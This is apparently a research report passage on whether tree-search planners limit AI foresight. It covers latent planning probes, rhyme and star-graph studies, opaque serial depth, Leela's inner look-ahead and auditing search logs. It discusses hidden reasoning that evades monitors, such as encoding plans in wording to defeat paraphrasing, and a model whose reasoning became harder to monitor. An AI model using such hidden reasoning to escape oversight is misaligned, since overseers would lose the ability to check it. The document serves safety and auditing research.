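MuZero's networks learned one task at a time and are much smaller than language models, so the percentages don't apply to Tree of Thoughts. But the results show that tree depth at run time can be a poor measure of foresight. The player without a tree had a search depth of zero, yet it chose moves it had learned from deep searches.

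### Making the limit bind more tightly

A developer who wants the depth limit to restrict foresight can start by keeping thoughts short. In the Game of 24, each thought is one equation, which leaves no room for a plan. Shorter thoughts require deeper trees. If a solution takes 200 tokens, thoughts of 50 tokens need four levels and thoughts of five tokens need forty. With k = 8 and b = 5, the number of nodes rises from 128 to 1,568, all of which need scores. Very short thoughts are also hard to judge, as Yao and colleagues say of single tokens. Even a short thought can name a distant goal, so allowing only specific actions that ordinary code can check is safer, but this rules out problems that need prose.

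The developer can also make the evaluator return a label without writing any reasoning first. This removes the written look-ahead from scoring but not any look-ahead the network can do in its activations. The controller would probably prune more good nodes and keep more bad ones, since the evaluator could no longer confirm that 5, 5 and 14 make 24 by writing out the sum. Yao and colleagues didn't test this change separately, so how much it would hurt performance is unknown. An auditor would also lose the evaluator's written reasons.

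A stricter measure is to train the value function only on near-term results. If it predicts rewards over the next m steps and nothing later, an h-step search takes at most h + m steps into account. MuZero's training target for Atari games does not meet this condition, because it adds the program's own estimate of all later rewards to ten steps of actual rewards. A developer would have to delete that estimate. The near-term results would also have to be measured events, because a person's or model's rating of a step may reflect where the step is expected to lead.

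This restriction can exclude most of the reward. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, a value function that stops after five steps can miss up to 5.9 of a possible total of 10. In the Game of 24, only the last equation earns a reward, so a one-step value function would give every first move the same score. Many other problems that people want a planner for also give no reward until the end.

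All three restrictions apply to what the controller stores and how it scores nodes, not to which thoughts the generator proposes. MuZero's policy still reached 90.3% in the test with no search, so a generator that has learned good first steps from final outcomes can propose thoughts that reflect distant consequences, even in the smallest tree.

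## How much a model can plan within one call

Even in a small tree, the generator may propose a step that fits a plan it has not written down. The plan's maximum length depends on how much the model can compute between one piece of recorded text and the next. In an ordinary language model, that gap is one forward pass, a run through the network's layers that produces the next token. A call that returns 20 tokens takes about 20 forward passes.

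### Information a model holds and information it uses

Researchers usually look for a hidden plan by training a probe, which is a small classifier, on a model's activations. A linear probe takes the activations h at one layer and one text position and computes softmax(Wh + b), which assigns a probability to each candidate answer, such as each word that could end the next line of a poem. The researcher fits W and b on some texts and tests them on others. If the probe predicts the later word well, the activations contain information about it.

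A probe that predicts a model's future tokens is not enough to show that the model plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, though the task needs no planning. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change the activations and observe the output. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies the activations at one position from the second run into the first, and checks whether the first run's output shifts toward the second's.

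Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for latent planning, forward planning and backward planning. In forward planning, the model's activations represent a later word or concept, and this representation causes the model to produce it more than one token later. In backward planning, this representation also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits. For example, a model completing "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning only, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was called.

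### Planning a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of both kinds. It reports experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, by researchers at Anthropic, its developer. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers intervened on such representations, the model ended the line with a different word and also changed the words leading up to it. The plan therefore spanned a seven-word line.

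Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express part of a model's computation as features that ideally each stand for one concept. Their simplest test was whether a model chose the right article before a noun it had not yet written. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right article is "an" because the noun that follows is "accountant". Only the 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the two smallest models always wrote "a". Features for the noun were active before the model wrote the article. Switching them off made "an" less likely where the model had chosen correctly, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely where the model had failed. In a similar test, models below 14B could work out that one dog was left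 but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

These plans reach one word past the next. In rhyming couplets, the Qwen-3 models seldom planned further. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it usually wrote most of the second line without preparing for the ending. Near the end, features that signal the close of a line of verse became active, and the model retrieved the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. To test for backward planning, in which the intended rhyme shapes the words before it, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for that sound and boosted those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, so the features do influence the ending. But the earlier words didn't prepare for it, because with the boost still on, the model reached the new rhyme equally often whether it continued from the altered line or the original one. A few features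 in the larger models did prepare short phrases, such as "in the night", a few words ahead.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested 14 open models from three families on couplets and found less evidence of planning than probing alone would have suggested. In each family, probes at the line break between the two lines predicted the coming rhyme better in larger models. In ordinary prose, probes aimed eight tokens ahead did no better than word frequencies, so the signal was specific to couplets. But when Ma and Rui patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, only one model responded at the line break. The table shows how often the second line took the other rhyme.

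| Model | Patch at the last word of line one | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads, the components that carry information between positions, move nearly all of the information from the last word of the first line to the line break around layer 30 of 62. The other models keep using the information at the last word as they write. Size alone can't explain the difference, because the largest Llama model has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B. The percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts, but the gap is large. *What's the plan?* (2026) used a different kind of intervention and also found that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters keep the information at the last word.

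The rhyme studies therefore suggest that some models of this size choose a word early and write toward it, while many others only appear to. The trend with scale suggests that today's largest models plan further ahead, but Hanna and Ameisen note that open research of this kind on models above 8 billion parameters is still rare.

### Horizons and unused branches

Also, some of the information a trained probe seems to find in a model may come from the probe's own training, so Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) avoided probes in *Internal Planning in Language Models*. They compressed blocks of activations into short codes and measured the mutual information between the codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about another. Their main models were small transformers they trained from scratch.

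How far ahead these models prepared depended on the task. On an artificial grammar, where most rules are local, the mutual information between the prompt's activations and the model's state at later tokens fell with distance, to about a fifth of its initial value after ten tokens. On a path-finding task, it stayed high. For short paths, it was higher for the second intermediate node than for the first, which would make sense if the model worked back from the goal.

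Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also built graphs with two correct paths and one decoy, none of which overlapped. When the model wrote one of the correct paths, its activations before the answer had 7.6 times as much mutual information with the other correct path as with the decoy if the paths were short, and 1.45 times as much if they were longer. In a planner, the log would list the path the model wrote, but the model's activations could also hold traces of a branch that appears nowhere in the tree. Like a probe, however, mutual information can't show that the model weighed the second path when it chose the first.

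### A star graph by hand

*The Depth Ceiling* uses task results to measure how many steps a model can work through before it writes its first token. The task uses a star graph, in which several branches of equal length extend from a central source. The model is given the connections in random order, along with the source and a target at the end of one branch, and must name the first node on the way to the target.

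Take a graph with three branches of three nodes each:

9–4, 7–3, 1–8, 2–9, 6–10, 7–5, 5–1, 7–2, 3–6

The source is 7 and the target is 8. The source connects to 3, 5 and 2, and nothing near the source distinguishes them, so a guess is right one time in three. The easiest method is to work back from the target. Node 8 appears in only one pair, with 1. The other pair with 1 leads to 5, and the other pair with 5 leads to 7, so the answer is 5, found in three steps. If the branches had only two nodes, the target's neighbor would be the answer and no look-ahead would be necessary, so the tests start at three nodes per branch.

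The experimenters trained each model on graphs of a single depth and gave it only the final answer to learn from. They measured its skill as (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k) for k branches, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. A model counted as reaching a depth if it clearly beat guessing for at least one of five values of k between 2 and 10.

| Model | Training or prompt | Greatest depth reached |
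|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 8 layers | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B, Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Prompt without examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Prompt with three solved examples | 7 |

Larger models handled many branches better than long ones. The small transformer failed with ten branches even at depth three, but every fine-tuned language model could handle ten. The small transformer didn't reach depth four even with 16 or 32 layers.

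Some of these limits are less sharp than a single whole number implies. Qwen3-32B solved five-step graphs almost perfectly with four or five branches but scored no better than chance with two, three or ten, so whether it learned the method in training seems to have been partly luck. GPT-5.4 declined gradually. With examples in the prompt, its average skill fell from 0.82 at five steps to 0.63 at six. Its limit of five steps without examples is partly due to a strict test on only 100 graphs per setting. At six steps with ten branches, its score corresponds to 25 correct answers, when chance would give about ten and passing required 26.

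OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and has since released GPT-6 Astra. No star-graph results for newer models seem to be public, so the seven-step finding describes models from early 2026, not the strongest current systems.

### Discovering a method and carrying it out

Language models trained on six-, seven- or eight-step graphs never did better than guessing, but models trained only on five-step graphs solved some of these deeper ones. *The Depth Ceiling* gives eight steps as the limit of this generalization, though its detailed results show GPT-4o beating chance four steps beyond its training depth, which would be nine. The models could evidently apply a method to deeper graphs than they could discover it on. When the experimenters instead taught language models to write out each step back from the target, 20 training updates were enough for graphs of depth 20, the deepest tested.

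Small transformers can also plan further when their training includes easier problems. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes small transformers trained on an even mixture of easy and hard graphs. One trained on look-aheads of up to 12 steps searched almost perfectly at those depths and extended this to 13 and 14, but no further. According to *The Depth Ceiling*, such a mixture can teach near-perfect latent planning over at least 15 steps, because each extra step repeats a computation the model has already learned. In that paper's own experiments, deleting written steps one at a time during training took the small transformer from three steps to six, but only on graphs with two branches.

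In theory, a transformer can plan much further ahead within one call. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can carry out depth-first search efficiently when it writes its moves as it goes, and that each further layer can double how far ahead it checks before a move. If the activations for every node already record what lies within four steps, one more layer can combine these records to cover eight, and ten more layers would multiply the range by 1,024. This construction searches exactly up to a fixed horizon, whereas large trained models appear to search approximately.

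The seven-step limit therefore depends on training as much as on transformers themselves. Ordinary text contains problems of every difficulty, so it resembles the graded mixture more than the single-depth training in the star-graph tests. Even so, ordinary training seems to teach latent reasoning slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. When a question about a person's year of birth required only one fact, every model was right at least 99.1% of the time. When the answer depended on an intermediate person, only the 8B transformers reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text.

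### Opaque serial depth

The star-graph tests measure what particular models have learned. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, instead calculate a design's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of operations it permits without passing through an interpretable step, such as a written token. The measure counts simple operations on one or two numbers. Operations that can run at the same time count as one step, so adding eight numbers in pairs takes three steps.

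A network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output computes its output in nine sequential steps. The first hidden layer takes two steps, one to multiply and one to apply an activation function. The second takes four: one to multiply, two to add four numbers in pairs, and one to apply the activation function. The output takes three, one to multiply and two to add. The formal definition uses the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so researchers calculate an upper bound from the network's own structure. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound ranges from 4,490 with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 with 27 billion.

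Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve the general problem of planning in a Markov decision process (the standard model of step-by-step decisions), even if the circuits are wide.

Architecture matters far more than ordinary growth in model size. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the width of the activations and T the number of tokens.

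| How the system carries information forward | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer that writes tokens | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent layers that pass activations from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer that feeds its activations back for n steps instead of writing | n × the depth of one pass |
| Lasting memory that stores activations | No fixed bound |

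Some models that feed activations back appear to use the extra depth for search. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) tested such models on chains of up to eight links. It took the activations from one hidden step of a run on a slightly altered graph and transplanted them into the original run. This could redirect the final answer, as expected if the model was working along the chain. One hidden step sometimes covered more than one link.

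The definition's weak point is the word "interpretable". Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the step alone, or whether training shaped the step to resemble human writing. Both checks leave room for dispute. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), by Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gives a more specific rule that an auditor can apply before training starts. A token ends the hidden chain of computation only if it got its meaning from pretraining on material humans can understand, the developers have added no new kinds of output, and they haven't made the tokens a code for some other kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning is allowed, even if it makes the model's reasoning garbled.

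Their estimate for a standard transformer is

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where d is the width of the activations, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets round up. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers and a width of 5,120. With 32,768 tokens of text, this gives 64 × (52 + 15 + 17) = 5,376. After fine-tuning on five-step star graphs, the same model beat guessing only on graphs of up to eight steps, so the measure gives a very loose upper limit on planning. The two versions also count operations differently. Sheffield and colleagues arrive at 1,954 for the smallest Gemma 3 model, less than half the earlier bound, so only figures from the same version are comparable.

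Opaque serial depth is an upper bound on how much hidden reasoning a model can do, and training determines how much of it the model does. Distilling a model to do several written steps in one pass hides more of its reasoning but leaves its opaque serial depth unchanged.

GPT-6 Astra shows why outsiders would like developers to publish the depth of their models' computation. According to Sheffield and colleagues, its written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think its computation may still be two or three times as deep as that of the models just before it, perhaps because it repeats some layers before each token, but they say it is unclear why its reasoning became harder to monitor.

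### What a controller changes

A planner that passes only text between its calls has the same opaque serial depth as one forward pass at the longest context it uses. Sheffield and colleagues apply this rule to systems that summarize their own work, keep written memories or consist of several agents exchanging text. The rule also covers the Game of 24 planner. Its 276 calls add a lot of sequential computation, but each hidden stretch of that computation ends at a token the controller can log.

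The controller can't shorten the stretches themselves. Cutting a reply from 200 tokens to 20 leaves the model less room to write out a search, but each of the 20 tokens still gets a full forward pass. Shortening the prompt helps very little. For Qwen3-32B, reducing the text from 32,768 tokens to 1,024 lowers the estimate by 6%, from 5,376 to 5,056.

Ending a call doesn't necessarily remove a plan either. A model's activations depend on its weights and the text it has been given so far. If the next prompt begins with the same text, the model will compute the same activations for that text again, including any plan they contain. To interrupt the plan, the controller has to change the text. RAP does this when it shows the model only the current arrangement of blocks, without the history. Sheffield and colleagues consider having a second system paraphrase the reasoning after every step or every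 few steps, to remove any code hidden in the exact wording. Each run would then take much more computation. Paraphrasing only occasionally wouldn't be enough, because the model could reason in code and then state the result in plain words.

A short hidden horizon can also extend the controller's horizon. If the depth limit is three thoughts and the evaluator can look seven steps past a leaf in its activations, the choice of the first thought may reflect ten steps. This assumes that following one link in a star graph is as hard as planning one thought, which is generous to the evaluator, since following a link only requires looking something up in a list. After the controller commits to a thought and searches again, the ten-step window moves forward by one. A scheme much longer than the window would have to appear in the text, or separate calls would have to arrive at matching parts of it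 independently.

The branching limits k and b don't restrict how many alternatives a model can compare within a forward pass. A pass can do only a limited number of operations in sequence but an enormous number in parallel, and in the star-graph tests, scaling increased breadth more than depth. One call could plausibly compare many short continuations and output only the best.

### Scores from a trained value network

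Both definitions of opaque serial depth concern language models that write text, so applying them to a planner with a separately trained evaluator takes some extra reasoning. If a prompted evaluator answers "sure", that ordinary word ends the hidden chain. A trained value network might instead return 0.83. Under the Redwood rule, this number doesn't end the chain, because its meaning comes from training on outcomes rather than from human writing. It also fails Google DeepMind's question test, because nobody can tell from the number what the network took into account.

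The chain therefore runs through the score and the controller's comparison, and ends at the text of the node the controller keeps. Finding the best of 40 candidates adds only about six operations. The planner's opaque serial depth is then the depth of one generator pass, or of one value network pass plus those six operations, whichever is larger. This depth stays near that of a single pass however many nodes the controller scores.

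Monte Carlo tree search complicates the count because its averages and visit counts carry over from one simulation to the next. Under a strict reading, they would count as a hidden chain that grows with every simulation. Sheffield and colleagues discuss a similar problem in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model in which repeatedly rescaling sets of 16 numbers adds about 12,200 to the depth. They argue for leaving out such calculations, which use no learned parameters and could hardly contain a plan. The same argument applies to the controller's bookkeeping, which is simple arithmetic in human-readable code, but not to the value network, whose parameters are learned.

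Sheffield and colleagues also mention a simpler rule under which any output of a few bits would end the chain. A score would then count as a readable step. This seems too lenient for a planner, which uses the score to choose which lines of reasoning to keep, even though the score includes no explanation. For the same reason, an auditor should be wary of their advice to leave out models that aren't general-purpose. That advice makes sense for a tool that researchers use to study a model, but a narrow value network inside a planner helps make the planner's decisions.

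If the evaluator passed its activations to the generator along with the score, and the generator used them to write the next thought and then passed on its own activations, the hidden chain would extend through every level of the tree. With one evaluator pass and one generator pass per level, ten levels would allow a chain about 20 passes long, even if the log still listed every thought.

A value network trained on final outcomes can take distant events into account in a single pass, as MuZero's does, even with a low opaque serial depth.

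## Inner look-ahead in networks trained alongside a tree search

If visible search replaces planning inside a network, networks trained alongside a tree search should do less planning of their own. The nearest thing to a test is Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess program built like AlphaZero. Several research groups have studied its network without the tree search and found that it looks ahead. How much this counts against the replacement argument depends on what Leela's training rewards.

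### The training target

Leela learns from games it plays against itself. Before each move, the network's policy and value estimates guide a tree search. Training then adjusts the value estimates toward the result of the game and the policy toward the share of the search's visits that each move received (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025). If the search visited move A 80 times, move B 15 times and move C 5 times from the root, the policy's targets are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05.

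The policy's loss is −Σ t(a) log p(a), where t(a) is a move's visit share and p(a) is the probability the policy gave it. The loss is smallest when the two match for every move. Suppose A is a sacrifice that looks like a blunder, and the policy gives it a probability of 0.10 and the other two moves 0.60 and 0.30. The search still spends most of its visits on A, because it finds a forced checkmate a few moves later. The loss is then 1.98, and matching the visit shares would reduce it to 0.61. To match them, the network has to pick out A in a single forward pass, before any search. It could recognize a pattern that often goes with such sacrifices, or it could work out some of the following moves in its activations. Training rewards either method if it predicts what the search will find.

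Leela is therefore a poor test of the argument for hard-coded search. External search can make inner search unnecessary if the reward goes to the network and the tree together, but Leela's policy gets no credit for a good move that only the tree found. A deeper search gives the policy more to predict, so it may increase the benefit of looking ahead internally. Training repeatedly distills the search into the policy, because a better policy improves the search, which then provides a better target.

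### Future moves in Leela's activations

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the tree search and gave the network one forward pass per position. It still plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine the activations for one square at a time. It was trained on the searches of an earlier Leela network instead of its own, but the training target was much the same.

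Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best line of at least three moves. A "move" here is one turn by one player, so the first and third moves belong to the player solving the puzzle. They discarded puzzles that Leela got wrong, and puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for those. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

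The researchers used activation patching to test whether the network uses information about the third move when it chooses the first. They altered one piece or square in each position, picking changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then, for one square in one layer at a time, they replaced the activations from the original position with those from the altered one and measured how far the probability of the correct first move fell.

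They measured the fall in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. In the middle of the network, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the strongest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares, leaving out the altered square and the first move's destination, which matter for obvious reasons. That effect averaged only 0.55, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 37%. In the example, the network's choice of the knight move therefore depends heavily on the information about h4 in its activations, although neither player will use that square until the third move.

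The information also moves between squares in a way that is consistent with look-ahead. One of the network's 360 attention heads often carries it from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination. Jenner and colleagues set the attention weight for this connection to zero and left the network's other attention weights, about 1.5 million of them, unchanged. In more than 10% of puzzles, this cut the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. Removing all 4,095 other weights in the same head had a much smaller effect.

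Other heads follow how particular pieces move. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the experimenters stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the move's destination square, so the network could still represent the move but not its effects. In 60% of the puzzles tested this way, blocking the heads for the type of piece that made the third move reduced the log odds by at least 1.5, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

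Finally, a probe was trained to read the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations. Given the first move, it identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The patching and attention experiments show that the network also uses this information.

These results apply to hard positions that the network solves, which made up only 2.5% of the original collection. Many of these positions begin with a sacrifice that the opponent captures at once, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines. They would require evidence of such comparison before calling the network's computation search.

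### Longer lines and rival moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for later moves in the same network. The fifth move's destination mattered in most types of puzzle, but how much depended on where the pieces landed. The seventh move, the player's fourth turn, seemed to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. A probe could identify its destination only weakly, though better than in a network with random weights. The head that carries information back from the third move also carried it back from the fifth and seventh, especially when the opponent had just captured on the square the player moved to.

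Cruz also chose 609 positions with two good first moves that the network rated about equally. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. This is consistent with the network weighing the two moves partly by what follows them. But when the opponent's replies landed on squares not shared with other moves, patching those squares had no significant direct effect, even though probes could decode the replies. A conventional chess search depends on checking the opponent's replies, so the network's method may be quite different. Cruz could not determine whether it was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

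Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to trace the whole computation of BT4, a newer Leela network. Like Hanna and Ameisen, they re-expressed the computation as features. For each of the network's top two moves, they found the 100 features that affected the move most when switched off. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features, or 7.05% of all the features in either set. This overlap fell to 1.63% when the network rated one move clearly above the other and rose to 8.39% when the two were close. Features for the same move also influenced one another much more than they influenced those for the rival move.

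Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning, which fits Cruz's evidence that the network handles more than one line at a time. But separate features don't prove that the network looks ahead along each line, because many of them describe the present board, such as which squares a rook defends. Some of the separation may also come from the network's design, since its last stage calculates each move's score from the move's starting and ending squares.

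### When the output overrides the look-ahead

Look-ahead can occur inside the network without determining its move. Sandmann and colleagues read off the move that each of Leela's layers would choose if the later layers added nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. Patching and probing gave much the same results in these puzzles as in the solved ones, so the network had looked ahead normally and then chosen a different move.

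About 87% of these puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers apply a general preference for safe play. To test this, they altered the activations in the next-to-last layer so that the policy put less weight on the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had missed. The preference is useful overall, since a policy read from the next-to-last layer is about 600 rating points weaker than the full network.

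The training target doesn't explain the mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on these puzzles with its original settings, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits. Ordinary tree search also corrects the mistakes, but it needs more work when it starts from the final layer's policy.

| Search budget in nodes | Puzzles solved with the final layer's policy | Puzzles solved with the next-to-last layer's policy |
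|---|---|---|
| 1 (no look-ahead by the tree) | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

A comparison of inner look-ahead in different networks has to examine their activations as well as their moves. Someone who tested only this network's final choices would wrongly conclude that it could not find these solutions and that the tree search did all the looking ahead.

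### Planning without a tree

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent network that keeps activations from one step to the next and updates them three times before each action. It had no tree search or built-in model of the game, and it learned only from rewards, over 250 million steps of play.

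The experimenters trained probes to predict, for every square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, these predictions form a map of the agent's plan. The maps grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several routes developing at once. The agent solved more levels if the experimenters first made it stand still for five steps. It began to benefit from these extra steps at about the point in training when the probes could first decode its plans well.

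The plans also control what the agent does. The experimenters built levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the activations so that the map showed the long route. Depending on the layer, the agent then took the long route in 90 to 99% of levels when the change was to its own path, and in 56 to 81% when it was to a box's path. Random changes of the same size succeeded in 4 to 34%. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reverse-engineers much of the mechanism that builds the plans in an agent of the same design.

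Inner planning therefore arises both with and without a tree search in training. Leela shows that a hard-coded search does not prevent it, but one network is not enough to tell whether the search strengthened or weakened its look-ahead. Comparing Leela with the Sokoban agent doesn't help, because they differ in game, architecture, size and training method. The chess network that learned from Stockfish's move values is more like Leela, but it also learned from the results of a search.

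### The missing experiment

A proper test would start with copies of one untrained network and train them in three ways.

| Role of the search | What the training rewards |
|---|---|
| None | Games won by the network alone |
| Partner | Games won by the network and the tree together |
| Teacher | Matching the tree's visit shares |

Leela has only the "teacher" kind of training. The argument for hard-coded search is about the "partner" kind, in which the network can rely on the tree to look ahead. Compared with a network trained with no search, the "partner" network should look ahead less if search replaces inner planning, and the "teacher" network should look ahead more if distillation increases inner planning.

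The researchers would then remove the tree and compare versions of the three networks that play equally well. Otherwise, the stronger network might look further ahead just because it is better at the game. They could apply the same patching and probing methods to puzzles all three networks solve, and read the middle layers on puzzles they miss. Equal strength isn't a perfect control, because if the network without search needs ten times as many games to catch up, it may also learn to look ahead from those extra games. A second comparison at equal training compute would help separate the two effects.

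No published study appears to have compared inner look-ahead in networks trained with and without a tree search. Hamrick and colleagues switched MuZero's search on and off during training, but they measured scores, not look-ahead inside the network. *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (2018) compares a Sokoban network with a built-in tree search to a version that has the same number of parameters and can do the same amount of computation, but whose search gets no information about later states. The two networks are well matched, but the paper compares how many levels they solve, not their inner look-ahead.

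*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared four kinds of Sokoban agent, including MuZero and the recurrent design described above. The task was to predict each agent's next five actions from its current state and action, with or without information about its internal computation. Access to MuZero's search raised the share of correct five-action predictions from 40% to 87%, while access to the recurrent agent's activations helped only moderately. For MuZero, however, the predictor received the most visited line in the search tree, not the network's activations, so the result does not measure how much planning the network did on its own. The agents also had different architectures and were not matched for strength.

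The closest study so far is *When Search Teaches Style* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Li and colleagues trained AlphaZero-style networks from the same starting weights on Go and on Gomoku, a game where players try to get five stones in a row. In some runs, a hand-written module steered the search toward moves that make or answer an immediate threat. They then tested every network with the module switched off to see how much of its effect remained in the weights.

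| Share of forced threats answered correctly | Gomoku | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the module, tested without it | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Trained with the module, tested without it | 26.3% | 33.8% |
| Trained with the module, tested with it | 100% | 99.6% |

The network learned some of the module's skill during training, but most of it disappeared when the module was off. What remained applied mainly to familiar kinds of threat, where training with the module improved the response by 17.3 percentage points, compared with only 1.3 on arrangements of stones unlike those in training. The networks seem to have learned to recognize particular shapes more than to work out threats in general. However, every network in this study trained and played with a tree search, and Li and colleagues did not measure look-ahead, so they tested only the effect of changing the search.

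### From board games to language models

Leela is a poor comparison for Tree of Thoughts, whose language model was never trained with the tree. It is more relevant to models trained on the results of their own tree search, as in Feng and colleagues' work and Chain of Preference Optimization. Like Leela, these models are rewarded in training for predicting what a search would choose.

Sandmann and colleagues see a similar process in reasoning models. Reinforcement learning samples several complete chains of thought, checks the final answers, and makes the tokens in successful chains more likely. As in Leela, the result of a search goes back into the network that guided it. But Leela's tree can raise a move that the policy rated unlikely, because values from later positions flow back to it. Sampled chains lack this correction, so training will rarely reward a good line of reasoning that the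 model almost never produces.

Jenner and colleagues note that chess may favor inner look-ahead unusually strongly. Its rules are fixed, its outcomes are clear, and the network must choose each move in a single pass. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, so it has less need to plan in its activations, unless developers train it to give the same answers in fewer tokens. Hidden plans are also easier to find in chess. Researchers know the best line in advance and can look at the squares where its moves land, but a language model's activations have no known location for a step it has not yet written. Jenner and colleagues therefore draw no immediate conclusions about language models from their results.

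Researchers could run the missing experiment on language models by training some copies of a small model on the choices of a tree search and others on correct solutions produced without search. Both sets would then attempt the star-graph task without writing any steps. Comparing how many links each set can follow would show whether learning from a tree search had lengthened or shortened the model's inner look-ahead.

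## Whether the recorded tree explains the choice

A controller's log can show how the controller chose among the thoughts it received, because an ordinary program made that choice by a fixed rule. The log doesn't reveal what the network computed while generating each thought. How much the log explains depends mostly on where the scores came from.

### What an auditor can do with a full log

A full log holds every prompt, every thought the generator returned, every reply from the evaluator and the score the controller took from it. For Monte Carlo search, it also holds the visit counts after each simulation. To repeat the run, an auditor also needs the random seeds, the version and settings of each model, and the controller's code, including its rule for breaking ties. Yao and colleagues published the code, prompts and search records for Tree of Thoughts, so outsiders can try to repeat its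 runs.

The easiest check is to recompute the choice from the recorded scores. In the worked Game of 24 example, the four first steps scored 5, 4, 3 and 0, and the controller kept two. An auditor can sort these scores and confirm that it kept the two highest, without calling any model. A mismatch would mean a bug or an altered log.

Repeating the model calls is less dependable. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) asked five current language models to pick the better of two answers, then sent the same prompts again. On a varied set of user questions, the models repeated 90.7% to 98.2% of their verdicts. The log therefore has to store the original replies.

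An auditor can also rescore the nodes with a second evaluator and see whether the same ones survive. Choices on which the evaluators disagree deserve a closer look, but agreement is weaker evidence because evaluators tend to make the same mistakes. Lukassen and colleagues compared their five models with eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. Adding irrelevant details, such as an invented citation, changed the verdicts of both kinds of model on much the same prompts, with an estimated correlation of 0.95. A second evaluator is more informative if it works differently, as a person or checking code does.

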